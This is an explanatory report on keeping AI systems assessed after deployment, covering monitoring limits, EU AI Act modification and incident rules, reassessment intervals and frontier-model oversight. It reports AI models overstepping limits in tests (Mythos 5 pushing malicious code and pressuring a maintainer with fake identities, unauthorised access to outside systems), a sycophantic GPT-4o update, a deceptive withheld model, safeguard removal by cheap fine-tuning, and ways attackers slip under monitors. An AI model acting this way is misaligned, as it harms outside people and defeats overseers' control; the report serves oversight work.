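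Some checks on a monitor can also be continuous. The bank already plants 20 false refund claims a month to see whether its staff catch them. It could plant 50 invented phone numbers in the assistant's outputs in the same way and count how many the scanner finds. If the scanner's catch rate fell from 80% to 30%, the bank would know within a month, without waiting for a reviewer. But this test can't show whether 0.5% was a sensible threshold, or whether the bank should also have been monitoring something else. A person has to judge that, preferably someone who didn't choose the metrics.

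APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lack the expertise to assess AI. Brown argues that a firm that can't evaluate an AI system once can't design software to evaluate it continuously. The firm could buy monitoring software, but it would have to judge the vendor's product without that expertise.

### What monitoring misses

NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' experience with these problems, drawing on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. The study records what experts find difficult but does not measure how often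 monitoring fails.

Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring. ETSI's specification, published after the workshops, partly fills this gap by providing a common procedure. But it leaves each organisation to choose its own metrics, and participants were often unsure what to measure. They also had no agreed answer on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" In ETSI's examples, continuous monitoring happens daily or weekly.

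A monitor detects only what its designers set it to measure, which is why none of the metrics in the bank's register detected the split refund. Participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. The bank's software records response times automatically, so they are likely to end up on a dashboard, but there is much less data on customers who give up and pay a wrong fee.

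A metric can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure once people have a reason to improve it, which is known as Goodhart's law. If the head of pricing gets a bonus for reducing wrong answers about fees, the easiest way to earn it is to have the assistant refuse the difficult questions. The error rate would fall, but more customers would have to phone the bank.

Attacks are harder to detect than drift. The 47 fraudulent refunds in the earlier attack would have raised the stability index for age groups by less than 0.001 on a day with about 3,300 ordinary conversations, whatever ages the thieves gave. The refund counter stopped that attack because it measured the damage directly. But a patient thief could take only five refunds a day, worth 1,000 euros in total. The daily number of refunds would rise from about 50 to 55, usually below the limit of 60, and after 15 days the loss would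 reach 15,000 euros, the most the board will tolerate from one attack. To catch this, the bank would also need to track refunds over longer periods or check what the refunded accounts have in common.

Even a well-chosen metric gives wrong results by chance. Suppose the assistant misstates fees in 0.5% of answers, half the permitted rate. A weekly sample of 400 will contain five or more errors about 5% of the time, so the assistant will fail two or three times a year without getting worse. If the true rate is 2%, twice the limit, it will pass in about one week in ten. If 20 independent metrics each give a false alarm 5% of the time, at least one will give a false alarm in 64% of weeks.

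This matters most for a living certificate, because a false alarm could revoke it automatically. The certification body could require two failures in a row, which would reduce false alarms on the fee metric to about one every seven years but delay the response to a real problem by a week. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a theoretical proposal for tracking AI risk, review newer monitors, including one that combines a few human-checked results with many machine-made ones and mathematically limits the rate of false alarms. They note that such monitors detect when a risk has crossed a threshold but don't identify its source. If the leak rate doubles, staff still have to work out whether the model, a new web form or the scanner is responsible.

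Many metrics also need a correct answer to compare with. The bank can check what the assistant says about fees against a price list, but it has no similar reference for how well the assistant handled a complaint. Rao and colleagues report that such reference data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Asking customers is only a partial substitute, because pop-up surveys tend to attract answers mainly from unhappy people.

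Privacy also limits monitoring. To find leaked phone numbers, the scanner has to read customers' conversations, and in ETSI's example the company keeps the evidence for 180 days. If that evidence includes the leaked data, monitoring creates another copy that someone could steal. ETSI requires encryption and restricted access, which reduce this risk. Sharing the evidence with an outside assessor is harder because logs may contain personal data that the bank can't legally pass on without consent. The bank could remove names and account numbers first, but then the assessor might not be able to tell whether a refund went to the right person.

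Finally, monitoring costs money. If an employee needs three minutes to check a conversation, the weekly sample of 400 takes 20 hours. Checking all 100,000 conversations a month would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 30 full-time employees. An AI reviewer would be much cheaper, but it would also need to be evaluated. In line with APRA's principle of proportionate monitoring, staff could instead read every conversation that leads to an automatic refund. The bank pays about 1,500 of these refunds a month, so this would take 75 hours, and staff might also notice tricks that no metric covers yet.

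## Deciding when to assess again

Software can check the assistant's answers about fees every week, but the bank can hardly hire two prompt-injection specialists for 80 hours every week, and a full conformity assessment takes even longer. The bank needs rules for when to repeat the expensive work: after a change to the system, after an incident, or once a set period has passed. No single trigger is enough, because a bank that reassesses only after its own changes will miss new attacks devised by outsiders, and one that waits for incidents will discover those attacks only after losing money.

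### When a change makes a new system

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if its current customer keeps using it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, explains that a modification is substantial if it happens after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose that the assessment covered.

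A new purpose is usually easy to recognise, as it would be if the bank started using its overdraft assistant to rank job applicants. An effect on compliance is harder to judge, and the Act's wording varies. The definition requires that the change affects compliance, whereas *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. A provider that followed the recital would reassess much more often than one that followed the definition.

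CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose AI system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to decide on promotions too, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear when the department only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, or adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page. New weights can change who gets an interview without changing the code or the training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying language model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. In each of these cases, the answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

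The answer also determines who is responsible, because a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments, published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, require the original provider to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. Without that help, the retailer would have to assess a system whose inner workings it had never seen.

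According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a provider reuse tests and documents in a new assessment if they cover aspects that the change doesn't affect. If the bank moved the overdraft assistant to new servers, it would have to reassess cybersecurity but could probably keep its analysis of bias. Without such reuse, a provider would face the full cost every time and have a strong reason to call every change minor.

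Ferrario asks the philosophical question of when an altered thing is still the same thing. In his example, a hospital uses AI to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays the same. The provider insists that this is still the certified system, but many clinicians disagree.

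Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it keeps the same function, the same commitments about what counts as working properly, and the same degree of success in meeting them. The new fairness rules and explanations changed the commitments, so unless the provider had planned them in advance, the hospital has a new system. The test is useful because it makes a provider write down its commitments before anyone argues over whether the system is new. Taken literally, though, it is too strict, since an update that makes a system more accurate also changes how well it meets its commitments. A provider that had to pay for a new assessment after each improvement might stop improving the system. A tolerance would solve this. For example, the bank could treat its assistant's degree of success as unchanged as long as the assistant misstates no more than 1% of fees.

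AI agents can also change without an update. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent may accumulate memories and adjust its behaviour to feedback. If the bank's assistant kept notes on past conversations, it might treat customers differently in December than in June, and nobody could identify the date of the modification. The bank would have to set a limit on how much the assistant's behaviour may change and measure the change against that limit.

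### Changes approved in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Planned changes to other systems can also avoid reassessment, because a change counts as substantial only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it.

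The FDA has a more detailed version, the predetermined change control plan. The US Congress gave the agency explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol.

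A hypothetical example in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI-based medical software shows the limits of a plan. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level suggest that the patient is becoming unstable. Under the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software and release the new version to hospitals if it raises fewer false alarms and still detects as many real emergencies. If the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer has to return to the FDA before marketing it for that use, because the plan covers only better detection. The FDA has also approved real plans. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, with a plan for later modifications.

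The bank could write a similar plan for its assistant. Staff would be allowed to change how the assistant answers questions about fees if the new version makes at most four errors in 400 answers and still resists every attack in the test set. They would not be allowed to raise the refund limit or connect a new tool under the plan.

The two systems differ mainly in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale, whereas the bank would write its own plan for the overdraft assistant, assess it and sign the declaration. CERRE points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A bank could be tempted to list "any later model from our vendor" as a foreseen change. That is hard to reconcile with a rule about changes fixed in advance, but no outsider would have to review the plan before release.

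Even a careful plan covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another, on the ward, uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm. The first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The ward system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on and may miss patients who are getting worse, although nobody has changed it. Both providers may have followed the rules. The hospital is best placed to test the two systems together, but it can do so only if someone tells it about the update.

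### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the limit is 10²⁵. If the bank used 10²⁰ calculations to make the vendor's model more polite, that would be 1/100,000 of the limit. If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, the limit is a third of a fixed threshold instead.

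This gives companies certainty, because they can count calculations before they start. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. But a change that takes little computing power can have a large effect. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The one-third rule may be a reasonable way to allocate the duties of a model provider, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide when a model needs new safety tests. The rule also doesn't determine whether a high-risk system built on the model needs a new conformity assessment, so modest retraining could still be a substantial modification of the overdraft assistant.

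### Updates the customer never sees

The bank can plan its own changes, but its vendor may change the model without telling anyone. The name used to call a model may refer to whichever version is newest, and a vendor can also alter filters or hidden instructions without changing the version number. The bank's rule that no customer may reach an untested version works only if the vendor labels its versions honestly and completely.

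A contract can help. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, and a breach can lead to a fine. This duty doesn't cover the refund assistant, so the bank would have to negotiate terms such as 30 days' notice and continued access to the old version, and a small customer may get neither.

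The bank can also look for unannounced changes itself by asking the assistant the same 400 questions every night. If the assistant normally answers 380 correctly, a fall to 360 would be very unlikely by chance, and the bank could stop and investigate. The nightly questions wouldn't reveal a failure that had risen from one conversation in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

Even a vendor that tests its updates can release a bad one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. On 2 May, the company explained that the update had done well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI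 had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update on the basis of the positive results.

The change had triggered an assessment, as it should, but the assessment didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong. A slower review with the same tests would probably have passed the update too. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can reward flattery, so a trial that measured what users liked was poorly suited to detecting the fault. The company hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems like this one as a reason to block a release even when the metrics are good, which gives more weight to the testers' unease.

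### Which results survive a change

If every change wiped out every test result, the bank would either stop updating the assistant or stop testing it properly. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry a list of the components it depends on and how critical each one is. A change then affects only the evidence that depends on the changed part:

| Evidence depends on the component | Small fix | Minor change | Major change |
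|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Only slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

Suppose the vendor replaces its model, a major change. The results from the red team's 80 hours and the sample of fee answers become invalid because both depend critically on the model. The test of the refund ceiling remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model. If marketing instead raises the refund limit to 500 euros, the fee sample remains valid, but the bank can no longer claim that its worst day costs 12,000 euros.

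While a retest is pending, the old evidence can support the existing permission to operate until a stated deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more power. Evidence with no declared dependencies needs a retest after any change bigger than a small fix, so a team can't avoid retests by leaving the list of dependencies blank.

The scheme works only if people know which components each system depends on. It would miss the ward alarm in CERRE's hospital if nobody had listed the surgical risk score as a component. Srivastava admits that the scheme doesn't model the accumulation of small fixes. Fifty could change an assistant as much as one new model, so he recommends that organisations set a limit on the total. The scheme is still untested, and its categories are defaults for each organisation to adjust.

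### After an incident

An incident is the clearest reason to assess again, since it shows that something in the earlier assessment was wrong or out of date. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

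Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
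| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* explains that a provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the provider's duties pass to a company that uses the system if that company can't reach the provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours. Under Article 73, providers with equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, possibly including banks, have to report only infringements of fundamental rights.

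If the overdraft assistant had rejected customers because of their nationality, the bank would therefore have at most 15 days to report it. The reporting duty wouldn't cover the theft of 9,400 euros through the refund assistant, because that assistant isn't a high-risk system. The duty formally took effect in August 2026 but will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

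Because reporting doesn't stop the damage, the bank also has to choose between limiting what the assistant can do (containment), rolling it back to an earlier version, and suspending the whole service.

Containment is often the cheapest response. Suppose a new fault causes seven mistaken refunds a day, worth 1,400 euros. If the bank suspends the assistant, staff have to handle all 3,300 daily conversations. At three euros each, that costs 9,900 euros a day. If the bank switches off only the refund tool, staff have to decide about 57 refunds a day, for around 170 euros. But a restriction has to block the route to the harm. Srivastava rightly doesn't accept reducing the number of users as enough for a serious risk, because an assistant that serves only 10% of customers can still be exploited by a thief among them.

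Rollback suits a fault that an update introduced, as in OpenAI's case. It doesn't help if the older version has the same fault, and it can undo fixes made since. Version 13 of the bank's assistant blocks six tricks that worked on version 12, so returning to version 12 would make all six work again. Rollback also requires the old version to be available, which is up to the vendor if it has retired the model.

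Suspension is right when nobody understands the fault or the possible harm is severe, but it has drawbacks that incident statistics leave out. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) simulated a system whose failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, with a human fallback that failed 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback was worthwhile only if the burden of using it for one task was less than 0.19 times the harm from one failure. A regulator who counted only incidents would have seen an improvement however large that burden was. For a bank, the burden includes customers waiting an hour on the phone to report a stolen card.

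Repairs can also destroy evidence. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance prohibits a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect the analysis, unless it informs the authorities. The bank should therefore save the exact configuration and the logs before it changes anything. Authorities can order their own measures, including a recall, within seven days of the report.

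### Working out an interval

Some flaws appear without any change to the system and cause no visible incident. The bank needs regular assessments to find these flaws, and it can estimate how often to do them. Suppose new flaws appear at a rate of λ per month, each flaw costs *h* euros per month until an assessment finds it, each assessment costs *c* euros, and the bank assesses every *T* months.

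On average, λ*T* flaws appear between two assessments. They can appear at any time, so the average flaw lasts for half the interval, *T*/2, and costs *hT*/2. The loss per interval is λ*hT*²/2, or λ*hT*/2 per month. Adding the cost of the assessments gives a monthly total of

*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2, equals zero:

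*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*)

If an assessment costs 20,000 euros, a new flaw appears every two months on average (λ = 0.5), and each flaw costs 10,000 euros a month, the best interval between assessments is √8 ≈ 2.8 months.

| Interval | Assessments, euros per month | Undetected flaws, euros per month | Total, euros per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 40,000 | 1,250 | 41,250 |
| 1 month | 20,000 | 2,500 | 22,500 |
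| 2.8 months | 7,071 | 7,071 | 14,142 |
| 6 months | 3,333 | 15,000 | 18,333 |
| 12 months | 1,667 | 30,000 | 31,667 |

Annual assessment costs more than twice as much as the best interval. If flaws appear independently, the chance that none appears in a year is *e*⁻⁶, or 0.25%, so a bank's year-old result is almost certainly outdated. With a four-year interval, the length of the longest certificate for an Annex III system, the total cost would be about 120,000 euros a month. But assessing twice a month costs more than assessing once a year, because each assessment is expensive.

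The bank will not know λ exactly. If it found six new flaws last year, its best estimate is 0.5 a month, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.09, which gives best intervals of 4.7 and 1.9 months. Because the best interval depends on the square root of λ, a sixfold uncertainty about flaws becomes only about a 2.5-fold uncertainty about the schedule. If software could do the same assessment for 200 euros, the best interval would fall to about nine days and the monthly total to 1,400 euros. This is the economic case for continuous monitoring, provided the software finds the same flaws as the people did.

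The formula assumes that every assessment finds every flaw. If each assessment has only a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the flaw lasts 1.5 intervals on average instead of half of one. The best interval then shrinks to 1.6 months, and the total cost rises to about 24,500 euros. If the testers keep using an old set of attacks that can't reveal a new flaw, they won't find it however often they assess the system.

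It also assumes that flaws appear at a steady rate, but many arrive with updates. If the bank tests every update and catches half of all new flaws that way, λ for the remaining ones is 0.25 and the best interval is four months. Good testing after changes therefore lets the bank schedule assessments less often. Monitoring and customer complaints have a similar effect, because they allow the bank to fix some flaws before the next assessment.

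Attackers break the assumption of a steady cost. A flaw might cost nothing for five months and then, when a thief finds it, 12,000 euros in a morning, which is more than the formula's figure for a whole month. An attacker who knows the schedule can also wait until the day after an assessment to use a new trick. The flaw would then last a whole interval rather than half of one, which shortens the best interval to two months. That is still far too long when attackers can break models in days, so the bank has to rely on the refund ceiling for protection between assessments.

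Finally, the formula counts only the bank's financial costs. It works for scheduling tests for mistaken refunds, but someone wrongly refused a loan may lose a home, and the bank doesn't bear that loss. When its errors harm other people, a bank that minimises its own costs will assess too rarely, which is a good reason for a regulator to set a maximum interval between assessments.

### Fixed intervals in China

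China has set such intervals for parts of the testing process. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee, called on providers of generative AI to keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for blocking content and update it at least weekly. It also called for at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025, so providers have to check it for the current intervals.

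These intervals apply to the test material and filters, not the whole system. This is sensible because old questions reveal little about new attacks. An inspector can also easily check whether a deadline was met, whereas people can disagree about what "regularly" means in the NIST documents. With fixed intervals, a small company knows exactly what it has to do.

But a provider could comply by adding one keyword a week. Keywords also do little to stop rephrased requests, so they work best when the authorities know which terms they want to block, as with much of the political content the Chinese rules cover. For the bank, the useful part is renewing the test questions every month, especially if the new ones come from recent attacks.

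### Claims with an expiry date

A certificate could also state how long its result holds and with what confidence. deVadoss proposes a "conformance claim" with a failure rate, a confidence level, a fixed configuration, a declared mix of uses, an expiry date and a fallback. The bank's claim might read: "In the mix of conversations filed on 1 June, version 13 misstates fewer than 5% of fees, with 97.5% confidence. This claim ends on 1 September or when anyone changes the configuration. After that, staff will answer questions about fees." To support the claim, the bank would need a fresh sample of 400 answers with at most 11 errors.

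Similarly, a standard US airworthiness certificate remains in effect only while the aircraft receives the required maintenance. deVadoss argues that an expiry date for AI would also make liability clearer, because a company that kept a system running past the date would have broken a duty it had itself put on file.

He criticises the AI Act for not stating the confidence level of a claim or how long it holds. The first criticism is fair, but the second is fair only for declarations that providers sign themselves, because certificates from outside assessors have a maximum term. Under his rule, any change to the configuration ends the claim, which is stricter than the Act. The rule is easy to apply, but a bank that updated its safeguards every week would need a new claim every week. Srivastava's method of retesting only what a change affects would be more practical.

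A company could also cheat by declaring an easy mix of uses. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments in which the company chose the mix for its own test. Systems whose true failure rate exceeded the limit passed 45.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the company declared the mix honestly. Penalties for declaring a mix that didn't match real traffic removed most of this advantage, but they require someone outside the company to see the traffic.

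Repeated assessment also gives a bad system more chances to pass by luck. In another simulation, each system went through a sequence of 24 certifications, and about 30% of the versions were exactly at the failure limit, where they should not pass. With the same test each time, 23% of the sequences included at least one false certificate. Making the test stricter after every round cut this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions passed. A third method, which allowed more room for error after each success, passed 92% of the acceptable versions and kept false certificates to a small share of the total, though a third of the sequences still had at least one. A regulator therefore has to decide whether to prevent every false certificate or to keep them rare. All these figures come from invented systems, so they show how the methods compare, not how often real certificates would be wrong.

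Such claims work best for ordinary use, where the bank can sample real conversations and measure how quickly the mix changes. The bank can't set an expiry date for resistance to attack in this way. It could still write "valid until the next red-team exercise on 1 September", but that date would reflect how long the bank is willing to take the risk.

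## Assessing frontier models between releases

A bank can't test its vendor's next model until the vendor offers it to customers, and by then the vendor's own staff may have used it for months. This delay matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. An assessment at public release comes too late to prevent harm from the vendor's internal use or testing of the model.

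### Harm before release

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the report, Anthropic also assessed the danger of misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developers' intentions. It considered catastrophic harm from misalignment less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. Agents inside a company may work on its code and help build the next model, which few customers' agents can do. Anthropic conducts a separate review before a model enters internal use.

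Outsiders can also assess companies' internal use of AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside those companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March. The assessment wasn't tied to a model release, but it was still point-in-time, and the companies have built stronger models since.

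Testing also carries a risk of harm, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. To find the limits of the models' abilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

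Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because customers can't get them in this configuration, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

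The incident also shows how a risk assessment can become outdated. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The institute was also slow to notice the problem. The actions began on 25 July, but the test itself had no monitor, and general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

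Anthropic took much longer to discover a similar problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January. Anthropic missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

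### What developers must report, and how often

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter for models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chapter's chairs, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Companies that sign it carry out light evaluations at milestones they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training, and a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market. They also report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

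Signatories update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, but a serious incident or an advance in testing methods can still require one. The full report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a company could use a model internally for a year without having to file the report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify (Mayer Brown, 2025).

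The public can't check these summaries. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from ten million dollars to one million. The July test would probably not have counted as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the model tried to deceive outsiders rather than its developer.

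In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. The government can therefore force a model's withdrawal as well as examine it, but the 30-day access period is still tied to a release.

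| Arrangement | Fixed interval | Event that triggers an assessment or report | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 6 months for reports on the most capable models; 12 months for the company's safety framework | Development milestones, release on the EU market, serious incidents, other major changes | The EU AI Office |
| SB 53 | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule, for internal use; 1 year for the framework | Release of a new or substantially modified model; critical incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public for release reports; the state for internal use and incidents |
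| Anthropic's risk reports | 3 to 6 months | A separate review before internal use | The public, with redactions; selected reviewers see more |
| US government access | None | A planned release, up to 30 days ahead | The federal government |

Under SB 53, a company reviews its framework every year but, as ZwillGen notes, updates it only if necessary.

Even a three-month interval is far too long to catch something like the July incident, which lasted about three days. Periodic reports are better suited to slower problems, which they sometimes reveal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously overlooked eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that filter dangerous requests. The gap affected its assessment of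 known chemical and biological weapons. A daily test with a few forbidden requests might have exposed such a gap within a day.

Anthropic sets the thresholds it reports against, and it changed two of them between its February and August reports, one for automated AI research and the other for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects that a developer may move a threshold once a model crosses it. A change can be justified, for example if the old wording was too vague to apply, but readers can judge this only if the company reports the result under both the old and new thresholds. Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful, but he changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed so much that it could have withheld.

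### An estimate just below the threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the speed of AI research. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI, evaluators have less time to find problems during each later assessment.

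Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two in the public version of its August report. The private version it gave METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

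In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the factor than "less than two". The suggestion is fair. "Less than two" was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was.

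METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, gives an idea of that uncertainty. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. With a margin that wide, an estimate of 1.97 can't show that a company is below two. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

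Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included.

METR published its findings 113 days after 15 July. If progress was twice as fast as before, that time brought as much progress as about seven months used to. The review was thorough, but it described models from an earlier stage by the time readers saw it.

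It was still worth doing. METR had also reviewed the February report, and METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about catastrophic risk but questioned something in this part of the report.

### A model that OpenAI held back

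A release gate can stop a model that fails. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

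OpenAI gave up a planned release of a leading model, and customers never had to deal with its faults. This is good evidence that developers' own release gates have a real effect. OpenAI had a clear decision to make on a known date, and some people had the authority to say no. Continuous monitoring doesn't automatically create such a decision point.

But OpenAI set both the gate and the standards itself. A decision not to release a model also doesn't settle whether employees may use it. A model that strays from authorised tasks may be more dangerous with access to a developer's code than in a customer's chat window, so decisions about internal use should also consider the same test results.

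### Reviews at three speeds

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of outside audits in which the frequency of each check depends on how fast its subject changes:

| What auditors check | When they check it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security arrangements, plans for incidents | On a schedule, for example once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, later training, incidents | When the event occurs |
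| The model's behaviour, its configuration, patterns of use | Continuously, with automatic alerts |

The system would have divided AISI's problem sensibly. Reviewers could have checked each year who had authority to allow internet access. The arrival of a much more capable model would have reopened the decision about access. A live monitor could have stopped the first unauthorised action on 25 July.

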